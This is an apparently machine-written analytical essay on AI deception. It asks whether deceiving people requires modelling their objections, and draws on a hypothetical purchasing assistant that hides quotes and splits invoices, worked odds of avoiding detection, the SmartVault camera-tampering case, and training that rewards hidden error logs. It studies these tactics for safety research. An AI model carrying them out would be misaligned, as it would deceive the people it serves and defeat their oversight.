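# What an AI must know about people's objections in order to deceive and steer them

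## What is being asked, and what kinds of knowledge about people are at stake?

Deception by AI systems is a central concern of AI safety, the field that studies how to keep such systems from causing serious harm. Most researchers who study deception ask whether AI systems mislead people, how often, and how anyone could tell. A narrower question is what a system must know about people to mislead them and get away with it.

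On one view, to mislead someone without her noticing, an AI has to hide what she would presumably object to if she understood what was going on. It therefore has to know what those things are, and a full list of them starts to look like a description of her values, so a competent deceiver ends up learning human values. The opposing view is that people skim documents, trust familiar names and get tired, and that an AI needs only a record of how they react to exploit this.

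It matters which answer is closer to the truth. If deceiving people for long requires understanding their considered values, then any AI that can do this to its overseers already contains a detailed account of what they care about, and researchers might hope to find it. If a record of people's reactions is enough, an AI could become very good at fooling them while understanding little of what matters to them.

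### Knowing values and caring about them

The question comes from an older argument. Many of those who warn about advanced AI expect it to understand human values well but not to be motivated by them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest of these writers, explained this position in the discussion under *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, a 2023 post by Matthew Barnett. He wrote that he had never thought it would be hard for a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) to predict what people would approve of. He thinks the hard part is shaping what the AI itself prefers.

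Barnett's post adds specification as a useful middle term between understanding human values and caring about them. An AI understands the values if it can predict people's judgements, and cares about them if it acts on them. People have specified the values if they have something they can consult to learn how good an outcome is. Understanding isn't enough for specification, because an AI that knows what people value can lie about it or stay silent. Barnett argued that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of that year, had made specification look easier than Yudkowsky and his colleagues had once suggested, since people could ask it which outcomes were good and get answers about as reliable as an average person's. Yudkowsky replied that getting something into an AI's predictions is different from getting it into its preferences. Neither of them doubts that a superintelligence would understand people.

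One obvious source of an AI's understanding of people's objections is its training data. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Joe Carlsmith points out that developers first train current systems on a vast amount of human writing, so the systems need human concepts such as "helpfulness" very early. Deception may be another source. In *Smart AIs Spot Lies and Opportunities*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares imagine an AI that saves merchants money by cutting a middleman out of a delivery network. They argue that the same general ability would find ways around human overseers who were slowing the AI down. Developers could train the AI to avoid anything the overseers would disapprove of, but Yudkowsky and Soares expect this aversion to last about as well as a trained belief that the Earth is flat, because a capable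 reasoner would keep encountering the truth.

If the delivery-network argument is right, a capable AI will know that its overseers object to certain things, but not necessarily why. It might know only which actions they object to, or it might understand in detail what they care about. The argument works equally well in either case.

### Deception, manipulation and steering

To deceive someone is to cause them to believe something false that serves the deceiver's ends, whether by lying, arranging true statements misleadingly or leaving something out. To manipulate someone is to influence their choices by bypassing or damaging their reasoning, through familiar means such as flattery, guilt and pressure. *Steering* is broader than either. It means influencing a person's choices towards an end the agent has chosen, by any means, including open and honest argument. The *target* is the person being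 deceived, manipulated or steered.

Other writers use "steering" more narrowly. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which sets out how its models should behave, forbids an assistant to steer users in pursuit of an agenda of its own. Its examples are psychological manipulation, concealing relevant facts, selective emphasis or omission, and refusing to engage with controversial topics. None of these requires a false statement. *How to solve deception and still fail*, a post on the Alignment Forum, goes further and argues that an AI can talk people into bad plans by making true statements in the right order. The AI need not be thinking manipulative thoughts, because it is enough that its training rewarded it for being convincing.

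Researchers disagree about whether deception requires intent. *Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues at DeepMind, 2021) uses a definition that does not require it, adapted from biologists who study animal signals. A signaller deceives a receiver when the receiver registers a signal, Y, and responds in a way that benefits the signaller and would be appropriate if Y meant X, but X is false. The paper adds that Y may be the withholding of a signal. For example, an assistant that normally flags faulty goods might say nothing about a bad batch, and a buyer might take its silence to mean that the batch is sound and buy it. By this definition, the assistant has deceived the buyer if the sale raises the score it was trained to raise.

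The clause about benefit separates deception from error, and it lets an observer identify deception without deciding whether a language model can have intentions. Kenton and colleagues define manipulation in the same way. The human's response must benefit the agent, and it must result from the agent bypassing the human's rational deliberation, inducing a faulty mental state or imposing a penalty for refusing. They admit that this definition is very broad and could include graphic pictures of what smoking does to the lungs, and even some jokes. They accept this because they would rather know about every such case and judge it afterwards. A later survey, *AI Deception* (2025), also defines deception by its effects rather than by intentions.

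Other definitions require intent. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) defines manipulation as deliberately subverting honesty, transparency and autonomy, and deception as the special case of deliberately causing false beliefs. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) defines deception as requiring an intent both to mislead the recipient and to achieve an objective. Shkolnikov gives the example of a system that flips one coin to decide whether to trade on insider information and a second to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time, the system trades and keeps quiet, which looks exactly like deceit even though it didn't choose silence for its effect on anyone.

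*Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) quotes a definition that takes a middle position, on which a system has intent if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. This standard is weaker than human intention but still excludes objects such as a coin.

The choice of definition matters because it can settle the question before anyone looks at evidence. Suppose the recipient believes the coin-flipping system's silence and lets it keep its gains. The system has then met every condition in the definition by effects while knowing nothing about people. (Kenton and colleagues meant the benefit clause to screen out chance, and over many runs it would, but this single case still fits their wording.) On Shkolnikov's definition, a deceiver needs at least some expectation of what the recipient will come to believe, because intending to mislead requires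 one. That is still much less than knowing what the recipient values. It seems cleaner to judge by effects whether someone has been deceived, and to investigate separately what the deceiver knew. The hard cases are then those where deception keeps working against a person who might well discover it.

European Union law takes a partly similar approach. Article 5 of the AI Act, which Mishcon de Reya reprints in *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices*, covers techniques that have the objective or effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour. For the article to apply, the techniques must be subliminal or "purposefully" manipulative or deceptive, and significant harm must be at least reasonably likely. The person must also take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.

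### Four kinds of knowledge

Suppose a charity hands its purchasing to an AI assistant. The assistant collects quotes, places orders and sends the invoices to the charity's director for approval. Somewhere in its training it has come to favour one supplier, and it keeps sending business there. What might it know about the director that would help? ("Know" here means only that the system holds information with which it can predict something and act on the prediction. It implies nothing about experience.)

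The director approves small invoices without reading them. An assistant that has learned this has a *reaction model*, meaning knowledge that predicts what a target will do or say when shown something. It can get a large order approved by splitting it into small ones. It doesn't need to know why she leaves the invoices unread. She may be busy or may trust the assistant, but it could learn the habit from a table of past invoices with amounts and approval times. Reaction models can also be very elaborate. A human simulator, a system that answers with whatever a human would believe after seeing the available evidence, has one that covers a person's beliefs in general.

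She does grow wary when one name keeps recurring. If the assistant knows this, it has a *suspicion model*, which predicts what would make a target notice an attempt at influence or look into it. The assistant can then space out its orders or send an occasional one to a competitor. Growing wary is also a reaction, but I name it separately because it can end the scheme. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes an experiment in which a model running a simulated stock portfolio received an insider tip. When it later had to report to its manager, its written reasoning sometimes included a plan to word the report "without raising suspicion". Shkolnikov objects that the experimenters supplied the role and the goal. That is a fair point about where the deception originated, but it has little bearing on what the model knew. The model had some idea of what would alarm a manager. It is harder to tell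 from such a phrase whether the model also had a view of what the manager would object to, and why.

Now suppose that the assistant drops any quote cheaper than its favourite's. The director never sees those quotes, so nothing makes her wary. She would object if she learned what had happened. This is an *informed objection*, one that a target would raise if they understood what was being done and what would follow from it. An assistant that can predict her informed objections can practise *selective concealment*. It hides only the facts that would lead her to object and shows her the rest, which looks much more honest than hiding everything.

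Suspicion and objection can each occur without the other. A recurring name would make the director wary even if the supplier were the cheapest and best available, but she would have no complaint after looking into it. The dropped quotes would never make her wary, though she would be furious if she found out about them. *How to solve deception and still fail* describes the general form of the second case, in which people approve a plan without asking about an effect they would consider important as soon as it came up.

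*Reflective values* are what a person would endorse after careful deliberation with good information. If the director had an afternoon to consider all the quotes and each supplier's wage records, she might conclude that the charity should accept a more expensive supplier that pays its workers fairly, even if her first response to the dropped quotes was that the charity had been overpaying. If the favoured supplier pays fairly, she could end up endorsing the purchase while still objecting that the assistant hid the alternatives. In that case the assistant could have told her about the wages instead of hiding the other quotes. If the favoured supplier pays badly, an assistant that knew only her objections would know what to hide from her but not which supplier she would choose on reflection.

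Parts of this scheme have precedents. Kenton and colleagues, drawing on the philosopher Iason Gabriel, list several things that "what a human wants" could mean, including revealed preferences (those a person's choices display) and informed preferences. A reaction model is close to revealed preferences, and knowledge of informed objections is close to informed preferences. Their list contains nothing like a suspicion model, which makes sense for a list of what a helpful system should aim at.

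The four kinds of knowledge don't build on one another. An old friend of the director may know her reflective values thoroughly without knowing that she skips small invoices. The assistant is probably in the opposite position. It sees her handle invoices every day and occasionally sees her grow wary, but it would see an informed objection only if the scheme came out, and it may never see her deliberate at length about anything. Most of what it knows about her objections and reflective values must therefore come from other sources, such as the charity's purchasing policy, her emails or the human writing in its training data.

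### Must, helps, has anyway

Three claims about each kind of knowledge are easily confused: that a deceiver must have it, that having it would help, and that the deceiver happens to have it anyway. Different evidence bears on each claim.

One counterexample is enough to disprove a claim that deceivers must know something. If the assistant can favour its supplier for years by watching invoice amounts, it does not need to know what the director would object to, at least for that job and with that director. That might change if an auditor asked suppliers for their original quotes. So a claim about what deceivers must know must specify who is being deceived, what they can check and how long the deception has to last.

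An honest AI seems to need a broader understanding of people's values than a deceptive one does. A commenter on *How to solve deception and still fail* observes that any statement will move some of a listener's expectations towards the truth and others away from it. An AI can therefore at best avoid misleading people in ways they consider important, and to do that it has to understand their values. But this applies to an honest assistant, which has to get everything important across, so it doesn't show that deception requires the same understanding. A dishonest assistant can be careless about most of what the director believes, as long as she doesn't find out about the quotes.

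One could test whether such knowledge helps by comparing two purchasing assistants, alike except that only one can predict the director's objections, to see which keeps its supplier in business longer. The better-informed assistant might well win, if only because it would not waste effort hiding harmless things, even if the other also managed for a time.

Carlsmith's point about training data and Barnett's about GPT-4 both support the claim that deceivers have the knowledge anyway. A model that has read so much human writing can almost certainly say, if asked, that a charity director would mind losing the cheaper quotes, but this does not show that it used that fact in its favouritism. Shkolnikov proposes a check for a related mistake in the trading experiment. A model that falsely denies a trade protects its gains, while one that falsely confesses to a trade gains nothing, so a preference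 for the false denial alone is evidence that the advantage of misleading plays a part. A similar check should work for knowledge of objections. An experimenter could change what the director would object to, keep her reading habits and wariness the same, and see whether the assistant changes what it hides.

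## Why might hiding a plan require knowing what people would object to?

Hiding a fact is risky because people may notice the gap it leaves or the falsehood that fills it. An agent that wants to stay unnoticed should therefore hide as little as it can. It can safely show people anything they would accept, so it only has to hide what would make them resist the plan if they understood it. To know what to hide, it has to predict what they would object to if they were fully informed.

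Resistance matters more here than disapproval. The charity's director might find the favoured supplier's catalogue ugly but still approve its invoices, so the purchasing assistant has no reason to hide the catalogue. The assistant does have to consider a trustee, an auditor or a rival supplier, who could also stop the scheme.

Human fraudsters usually try to hide their fraud. *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), a study by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, covers 2,402 cases in which people defrauded the organisations they worked for. Only 11% involved no concealment. Fraudsters created false physical documents in 39% of cases and destroyed or withheld real ones in 19%, so they seem to fabricate evidence more often than they remove it. Examiners eventually learned of every one of these schemes, so the figures can't show how often concealment succeeds.

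### The purchasing plan in numbers

A worked example shows how much an agent could gain by hiding less. All its numbers are stipulated, and nobody has measured them. Suppose the assistant plans to move nearly all of the charity's orders to its favourite supplier, and the plan involves 20 facts that the director might come across. She wouldn't mind 16 of them, such as the supplier's delivery days or the address of its warehouse. The other four would make her stop the plan:

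- The assistant dropped the cheaper quotes.
- It split one large order into small invoices.
- It wrote the product specification so that only its favourite could meet it.
- It agreed to a contract that renews itself unless she cancels in a particular week.

Each fact the assistant hides carries an independent 5% chance that the director will notice something missing and start asking questions, which would end the scheme. If the assistant hides all 20 facts, it succeeds only if she misses every gap, which has a probability of 0.95²⁰, or 36%. If it knows which four facts she would object to, it can hide only those, and the same plan succeeds with a probability of 0.95⁴, or 81%.

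Suppose the assistant lacks this knowledge and hides the four facts that look worst. These are the dropped quotes, the split order, a late delivery that the director has long forgiven, and a lawsuit that the supplier won. The last two wouldn't bother her. The assistant leaves the specification and the renewal clause in view because they look routine. If she has a 30% chance of understanding each of those two, the assistant succeeds 0.95⁴ × 0.7², or 40%, of the time, which is barely better than hiding everything.

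In general, an agent that hides *h* facts and leaves *m* objectionable ones in view succeeds with probability (1 − *g*)ʰ × (1 − *u*)ᵐ. *g* is the chance that someone notices a given gap, and *u* is the chance that someone understands a given visible objectionable fact. The table applies this formula to the purchasing plan, with *u* at 30% throughout.

| What the assistant hides | Success with a 5% chance per gap | Success with a 0.1% chance per gap |
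|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 24% | 24% |
| All 20 facts | 36% | 98% |
| The right four | 81% | 99.6% |
| Four facts, two of them right | 40% | 49% |
| Eight facts, including the right four | 66% | 99.2% |

When the chance of detection per gap falls to 0.1%, knowing the director's objections adds almost nothing, because hiding everything already works 98% of the time. Guessing from appearances is then much worse than hiding everything. The argument therefore depends on hiding being risky, because an agent that doesn't know the director's objections can hide everything when the risk is low.

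The bottom row shows that the assistant can rely on crude guesses about the director's objections if it errs on the side of caution. With a 5% chance per gap, missing one objectionable fact hurts it about as much as seven needless gaps. It should hide a fact whenever the chance that the director would object, multiplied by *u*, is greater than *g*. With these numbers, it should hide anything she has more than a one-in-six chance of objecting to. An agent can follow that rule while being quite unsure what she thinks about most things.

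Assuming that the chances are independent overstates the advantage of selective concealment. Suppose that half of all directors never check anything and the other half have a 10% chance of noticing each gap. The average chance is still 5%, but hiding everything now succeeds 56% of the time and hiding only the right four things succeeds 83% of the time. The advantage shrinks from roughly 45 percentage points to 27 because some directors will miss 20 gaps as easily as four.

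Repeated checks have the opposite effect. If the director has a fresh 5% chance of noticing each gap at every quarterly review, an assistant that hides the right four facts goes undetected through five reviews 36% of the time. One that hides all 20 does so less than 1% of the time. *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) describes how small risks add up in the same way in human conspiracies. In its model, each of *N* conspirators has a small chance *p* of leaking in a given year, and one leak exposes them all. The expected number of leaks a year is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ, so exposure becomes more likely with more people or more years. From three real scandals, Grimes estimated that *p* is at least about four in a million. He deliberately used assumptions that favour the conspirators, such as counting all 30,000 staff of the US National Security Agency as in on the secret of its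 surveillance programme PRISM. An AI working alone has no accomplices who might talk, so its risk depends more on the number of gaps than on the number of people.

### New plans and late discovery

So far the assistant could use a list of everything the director has complained about, hiding whatever matched the list and showing her the rest. This would work until a plan included something she had never come across. She may have complained about overcharging and late deliveries, but she has never seen anyone rig a specification, so rigged specifications aren't on the list.

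To foresee that she would mind, the assistant has to connect the new case with the reasons behind her old complaints. Perhaps she wants donors' money to go as far as possible, or thinks suppliers deserve a fair chance. An agent that considers many kinds of plan will need to know many such reasons, and so will need to know something about what people value.

This argument is weaker than it looks for everyday schemes, because most tricks that are new to the director have been used before. The fraud classification published by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners already includes bid rigging and invoice kickbacks, and an AI that had read enough such material could learn that people object to the rigged specification without understanding why. The argument is stronger for plans that nobody has tried. Safety researchers worry most about those plans, since they expect very capable systems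 to find strategies that people haven't thought of.

An agent that relies on past reactions also has a problem with timing. The director approves nearly every invoice when it arrives, so a reaction model built from her responses will predict more approvals. But the response that ends the scheme may come a year later, when someone shows her the whole pattern. In the cases ACFE studied, the median fraud lasted 12 months before detection, and 5% lasted more than five years. Tips exposed 43% of the frauds, and 11% of those tips came from vendors. If a losing supplier tells the director where her orders have been going, she will make an informed objection, and her past approvals will have given the assistant little warning of it.

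Exposure can take much longer than that. In the Tuskegee syphilis study, US health officials withheld penicillin from infected Black men. Grimes counts 25 years from when the study became unethical to its exposure in 1972. Public attitudes can change over such a period, so someone who wanted to keep a secret that long would have to anticipate what people would object to decades later.

Later discovery matters only to an agent that has something to lose by it. *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*, an essay on the blog Cold Takes, describes a hypothetical model called Alex that has a chance to raise its reward by irregular means. Alex would probably understand that its developers could find out later and penalise or retrain it. This might deter Alex if it cares about something further off, but not if it cares only about short-term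 reward. Similarly, an assistant that wanted only this month's order for its favourite could ignore next year's phone call, and it could learn all it needed from the director's record of approvals.

### Hiding everything

An agent that doesn't know what people object to can try to hide everything. The table shows that this works well if each gap raises little suspicion, which is true of many gaps in practice. The director doesn't expect to see how the assistant scores suppliers internally, so she won't notice that the scores are missing. She does expect to see quotes and would ask for them if none arrived.

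In economic theory, if people expect information and treat silence as bad news, anyone with reasonably good news has a reason to share it, which makes those who stay silent look even worse. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this with a laboratory game between senders, who held private information, and receivers, who had to act whether or not the senders disclosed it. The senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers weren't sceptical enough about what was withheld, at least when they didn't get repeated feedback. An agent that hides everything may therefore arouse less suspicion than the theory predicts.

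In the same experiment, how much the senders withheld depended strongly on what they expected receivers to do, and those expectations were accurate on average. So the senders were using a reaction model, and it worked well. But the game was so simple that it was presumably obvious which information was unfavourable. The purchasing assistant would have to work that out for itself, which is what the hard part of the argument is about.

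People can also make it riskier for the assistant to hide everything. If the charity requires it to log every quote it receives, an empty log will stand out, so the assistant has more to gain from knowing what the director would object to and hiding only that. But an auditor who compared the full record with what the director saw would find the four missing facts, which would show what the assistant expected her to object to. The auditor couldn't learn this from an assistant that hid all 20 facts. If selective concealment does draw on knowledge of people's objections, then what a system chooses to hide is a good place to look for that knowledge.

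### Sticking to plans that look ordinary

The assistant could also avoid the problem by having very little to hide. Suppose it favours its supplier only when two quotes are within a few pounds of each other, as any buyer might. It needs to know what ordinary purchasing looks like, which it can learn from old invoices, but it doesn't need to know what the director would mind. Trial and error might also find plans like this without that knowledge.

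This is a good reply for an agent with modest aims. But the assistant would lose most of the business it wanted to send to its favourite, since it would have to pass up every order where a rival is clearly cheaper. An agent that needed something unusual, such as control of the charity's bank account, might have no ordinary-looking plan.

Ordinary-looking plans can also add up to something objectionable. No single near-tie would trouble the director, but she might well object if she saw that 200 in a row had gone the same way. The assistant could make its overall pattern look ordinary too by sending some of the near-ties elsewhere. It would then lose still more business, and it would need a suspicion model to guess which patterns anyone might check. It would need to know the director's objections only if it wanted to find out how far it could depart from ordinary practice before it mattered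 to her.

### A boundary is less than a ranking

Even if a deceiver has to know what people would object to, it may need far less than an account of their values. The assistant only has to sort the facts in its plans into those that would provoke resistance and those that wouldn't. Someone trying to do what the director wants would need something more like a ranking of outcomes from best to worst.

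The difference is large even in the purchasing example. There are 4,845 ways to choose four facts out of 20, so about 12 well-chosen yes-or-no questions would identify the right four. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ ways to rank 20 outcomes from best to worst, so identifying the right ranking would take about 61 questions. A ranking of everything the director cares about would also include many outcomes unrelated to purchasing.

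The boundary between what a person would accept and what they would resist doesn't determine how they rank things on the same side of it. The assistant might know that the director would object to both the dropped quotes and the rigged specification without knowing which she would mind more. It also wouldn't know what she would have done with the savings. Someone who knew her full ranking and the point below which she would resist could work out the boundary, but the reverse is impossible.

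However, a yes-or-no answer can take a lot of work to reach. Jurors may need weeks of evidence to get a verdict right. For office supplies, a few dozen rules would probably cover nearly everything a director might object to. A general-purpose AI would also have to judge whether people would object to plans involving medicine, politics or their private lives. It would often face plans unlike any it had seen, so it would need some way to judge them.

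It is unclear what kind of knowledge this would require. The AI could understand people's reasons, in which case the boundary would be only a small part of what it knew about their values, or it could have a rough sense that a plan resembles things people have disliked before. A rough sense is more viable than it first seems, because in the example an agent that hides eight facts to be sure of covering four still succeeds two times in three. It works badly when an objectionable fact resembles nothing that people have complained about, as with the renewal clause. How much a deceiver gains from a deeper understanding depends on how often that happens and how likely people are to understand such facts when they see them.

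### Keeping knowledge of people away from AI

If deceiving people takes detailed knowledge of them, developers might make an AI safer by never letting it gain that knowledge. Several researchers have suggested this, and their proposals are the closest precedents for the argument.

Arbital's online reference entry *Behaviorist genie* describes a genie (an AI that carries out limited tasks for its users) that can't model minds in more detail than its developers have approved. One purpose of the restriction is to stop the AI from manipulating its programmers. The entry suggests that the AI might still have a fairly sophisticated model of some of the programmers' intentions, as long as the model isn't good enough for psychological manipulation. It may be hard to give the AI such a model without also making it able to manipulate them. An AI that knows what its programmers are trying to achieve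 already knows a good deal about what they would object to, so it could work out what to hide from them even if it didn't know how to flatter or pressure them.

Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant argued in "Thoughts on Human Models" (2019) that AI designs that rely on models of people carry their own risks, and that researchers should put more effort into designs that don't use such models. Garrabrant worried that modelling people is in some sense close to deceiving them. He has since put more weight on a problem for overseers. He thinks people might learn to distinguish an AI that is reasoning about physics from one that is reasoning about people, but he is much less hopeful that they could tell whether an AI is reasoning about people to help them or to manipulate them. This second worry doesn't depend on whether a deceiver needs to know anyone's objections.

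In one version of the idea, called STEM AI, developers would train a system only on science, engineering and mathematics problems. They would use tools to inspect its internal workings and check that it wasn't thinking about anything else. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) suggests that such a system couldn't trick people "to nearly the same extent" as one with complex models of human behaviour. This is reasonable as a claim about degree, but a STEM AI could still withhold all its plans if nobody was in a position to notice what it had left out.

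Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, warn that anyone with a detailed enough model of a person could use it to deceive them, by working backwards from a belief to what the person would have to see or hear to adopt it. This warning is about reaction models and doesn't involve objections. An agent that could make the director believe there were no cheaper quotes wouldn't need to understand why she cared about them, but it would need some reason to choose that belief over the others it could give her.

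In discussing preference learning, in which an AI works out what people want from what they say and do, Critch and Krueger suggest that an AI or institution with a precise understanding of people's preferences could win their trust by satisfying their short-term wishes, then exploit that trust in ways they would later regret. To do this deliberately, it would have to know the difference between what pleases people now and what they would object to later. Critch and Krueger add that models of human thinking could be used to manipulate people, and that social media companies already use models of their users to build addictive features. They present these risks as things that might happen, and they say that detailed models of people would help a deceiver, but not that a deceiver must have them.

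Critics doubt that developers could keep this knowledge from a capable AI, or would want to. A commenter on the Arbital entry would be shocked if people gave up so much usefulness for safety. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, thinks that a somewhat superhuman system that knew nothing about people would struggle to turn on them successfully. He expects this protection to fade as systems become more capable, because a system with its own goals might want more resources, which would give it a reason to study the people around it.

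Human oversight also teaches an AI about people. Shah and Garrabrant agree that an AI will learn more about its overseers if they judge how it reasons as well as the results it gets. Developers who correct an assistant each time it proposes something objectionable are giving it labelled examples of what they do and don't object to. This may train the assistant to avoid objectionable plans, but if the training fails, they will have shown it what to hide.

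## Can an AI deceive by predicting only what people will believe?

An agent that practises selective concealment starts with a plan and then works out what to hide. An agent could instead consider thousands of plans, predict how each would look to the people watching, and carry out the one that looked best. That plan might be deceptive, and the agent could have chosen it without predicting what anyone would object to.

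### The SmartVault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical system of this kind. The SmartVault is a building that uses many sensors and machines to protect a diamond from thieves. Its owners can watch the diamond through a camera, but they don't know how to operate the machines, so they build an AI to do it.

The AI has three parts. A *predictor* takes the camera footage so far and a sequence of actions the building could take, and outputs the video the camera would show next. A second model, trained on people's ratings of such videos, predicts how good each one would look to them. A search procedure tries many action sequences and carries out the one with the highest predicted rating. People can't follow most of these sequences, but they can recognise a video of a diamond sitting safely on its pedestal.

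Searching for the plan most likely to produce a reassuring video works well as long as the best way to show a safe diamond is to keep the diamond safe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best honest defence keeps thieves out 95% of the time, while another plan feeds the camera a recording of the diamond and produces a reassuring video 99% of the time, whatever happens in the room. The search will choose the recording. The owners will then form a false belief because that belief raises the plan's score. This counts as deception if deception is defined only by its effects, even though no part of the system aims to fool anyone.

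More cameras would make tampering harder, but Christiano and colleagues don't want to rely on them because a capable enough system might get around any set of sensors. They also think it is dangerous to have an AI search for ways to fool people while people keep adding sensors to stop it.

### Two ways to answer a question

The predictor seems to hold information that the owners lack. If the camera will show a diamond only because a recording is playing, the predictor must account for the recording to predict the video correctly. Christiano and colleagues ask whether people could train a *reporter*, a component that reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" The obvious method is to train it on easy cases, where a weak AI runs the vault, any tampering is blatant and people know the right answers, and then hope that it still answers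 truthfully in cases people can't judge.

To show how this could fail, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the human both reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables with arrows showing which ones depend on which. A reasoner who knows some of the values can use the net to work out how likely the others are. The human's net has a variable for where the diamond is, while the predictor's might instead have a variable for what is at each point in space. Real AI systems are messier, but a method that fails in this simple case is hard to trust with them.

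A *direct translator* converts the values the predictor has worked out into the human's concepts. Here, it would search the points in space for the diamond, then report whether the diamond was inside the vault, in a robber's bag or out of the country.

A *human simulator* takes only the action sequence and the video from the predictor. It runs them through a copy of the human's net and gives the answer a person would reach after seeing them. It ignores everything the predictor has inferred about events off camera.

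Here is how each would answer the question "Is the diamond in the room?":

| What happens | Human simulator | Direct translator |
|---|---|---|
| The vault stops a clumsy thief | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes the diamond in full view | No | No |
| A thief takes the diamond behind an obvious photograph of it | No | No |
| A thief takes the diamond while the camera shows a perfect recording | Yes | No |
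| The diamond is safe, but a trick of the light makes the pedestal look empty | No | Yes |

People can reliably label only cases like those in the top three rows, so the training data contains only such cases. Both reporters answer all of them correctly, so the training gives the translator no advantage.

Labelling mistakes make the problem worse. If a trick of the light fools the labellers in a few training cases, the simulator gets a perfect score by reproducing their wrong answers, while the translator gets a lower score for answering correctly.

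Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, proved versions of both points. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that follow a learnable pattern, any agent that performs optimally under all conditions will be a simulator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a method that selects only for good performance might produce either a simulator or an honest agent. For example, an AI trained on an engineer's labels of code might learn to predict which code works, or which code the engineer would approve. The second result means that such a method can't guarantee honesty, but it doesn't show how often training would produce a simulator. Both proofs also assume that the human and the AI share the same variables, so they don't address the problem of translating between different concepts.

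### What predicting an objection would add

The vault's search needs only predicted videos and predicted approval. To predict an informed objection, the system must also translate the hidden facts into human concepts, turning values about wires and positions into "the camera is playing a recording and the diamond is gone". It must then predict how the owner would judge those facts.

Let *b*(*v*) be what the owner would believe after seeing video *v*, let *t*(*w*) be the true state of the world, *w*, translated into her concepts, and let *J* be her judgement of a situation described in those concepts. The search looks for plans with a high *J*(*b*(*v*)). She has an informed objection when *J*(*t*(*w*)) is low. A human simulator computes *b*, and a direct translator computes *t*.

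Since *J* appears in both expressions, a system that predicts approval has already learned some of what the owner values, such as that she likes to see a diamond on the pedestal and dislikes an empty one. If it could translate the hidden theft into terms she understands, it could probably predict her judgement of that too, because people have given low ratings to videos of obvious thefts.

Predicting the judgement is harder when people have never rated anything like the hidden fact. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) includes an extreme example, in which the researchers pretended to prefer any poem that mentioned the sun. They tried to pick the better poem from each pair with a method that draws out a language model's own judgements without human labels. The method did no better than guessing. The model had the relevant fact, since the word "sun" was in the text, but it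 had no information about how the researchers would judge it.

An AI can also learn from ratings to deceive, without taking either step. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method of training AI systems on people's ratings. It covers cases where the raters see only part of what happened. In one example, an assistant installs software and can send error messages where the user won't see them. If the log she sees is empty, she can't tell whether the assistant hid a failed installation or never tried.

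Suppose, using invented numbers, that she values a skipped installation at 0, a visible failure at −5 and a hidden failure at −8. If she thinks half of all empty logs conceal a failure, an empty log is worth −4 to her on average, which is better than a visible failure. A successful installation looks the same to her whether or not the assistant hides errors, so training rewards the assistant for hiding them, even though a hidden failure is the outcome she likes least. Training favors honest logging only if she thinks more than five in eight empty logs conceal a failure. When Lang and colleagues trained simulated agents on their version of the example, the agents switched to honest logging exactly where the theory predicted.

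The assistant never has to predict that the user would mind having errors hidden from her. It also can't fully learn from her ratings how much she would mind, because she gives a successful installation the same rating whether or not the assistant hid errors.

### How much a human simulator knows

To predict what someone will conclude from a video, a human simulator needs a model of her concepts, her beliefs about how things are connected and the way she draws conclusions. A direct translator needs only a rule for recognising each of her concepts in the predictor's calculations. Christiano and colleagues therefore considered penalising complex reporters, which might favour the translator over the simulator. But if the predictor's net is large enough, the translation rules could become more complex than the whole model of the human.

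Simulating people is also difficult in practice. Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, compared six language models with 391 people in the UK who had reconsidered their views on three topics after reading Reddit comments. When the researchers gave the models each person's starting views, five of the six showed no systematic bias in either direction, though they still made errors about individuals. None of the six could infer the starting views. A model therefore needs a good deal of information about what people already believe in order to simulate them this way.

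Better training data could make a human simulator more knowledgeable. Christiano and colleagues consider having one person plan the tampering and label the results, since she would know about tricks that an observer would miss. These labels would catch a reporter that simulates an ordinary observer. But a reporter that simulates a very thorough observer, who checks for every weakness the planner might have used, could still pass. If AI assistants helped the labellers understand more, the reporter could simulate someone with that help. Its answers would then be wrong only about tampering that even this person would miss.

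A good enough simulator could even predict some informed objections without a translator. Someone could use it to predict what the owner would conclude if she saw the view from a second, working camera, and then how she would judge that. Similarly, the charity's purchasing assistant could predict what the director would say if an auditor showed her the missing quotes. This works only if the system can produce evidence that would make the hidden fact clear to a person. It fails if the tampering relies on physics nobody understands. A search only for a good-looking video also doesn't require these predictions.

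The predictor also has to represent the tampering, even if the reporter ignores it, so the system may contain both the hidden fact and a detailed model of the owner. But the predictor could represent the recording as just another cause of what appears on the screen, like a change in the lighting. The system would represent it as objectionable only if some part of the system connected it to the owner's judgement, and in the SmartVault the rating model receives only the video. The system could therefore have all the information it needs to predict that she would object, yet never make that prediction.

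An AI could even predict what people will believe before the facts are settled. Christiano and colleagues describe a robber who tampers with a camera so well that nobody will notice, and who will steal the diamond only if he can do so undetected. Once he has tampered with the camera, people will certainly believe the diamond is safe, but it is not yet certain that he will take it. If training rewards the reporter for saving computation, it might predict this belief and output that the diamond is safe, without working out whether there is anything for people to object to.

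### Recognising a human simulator

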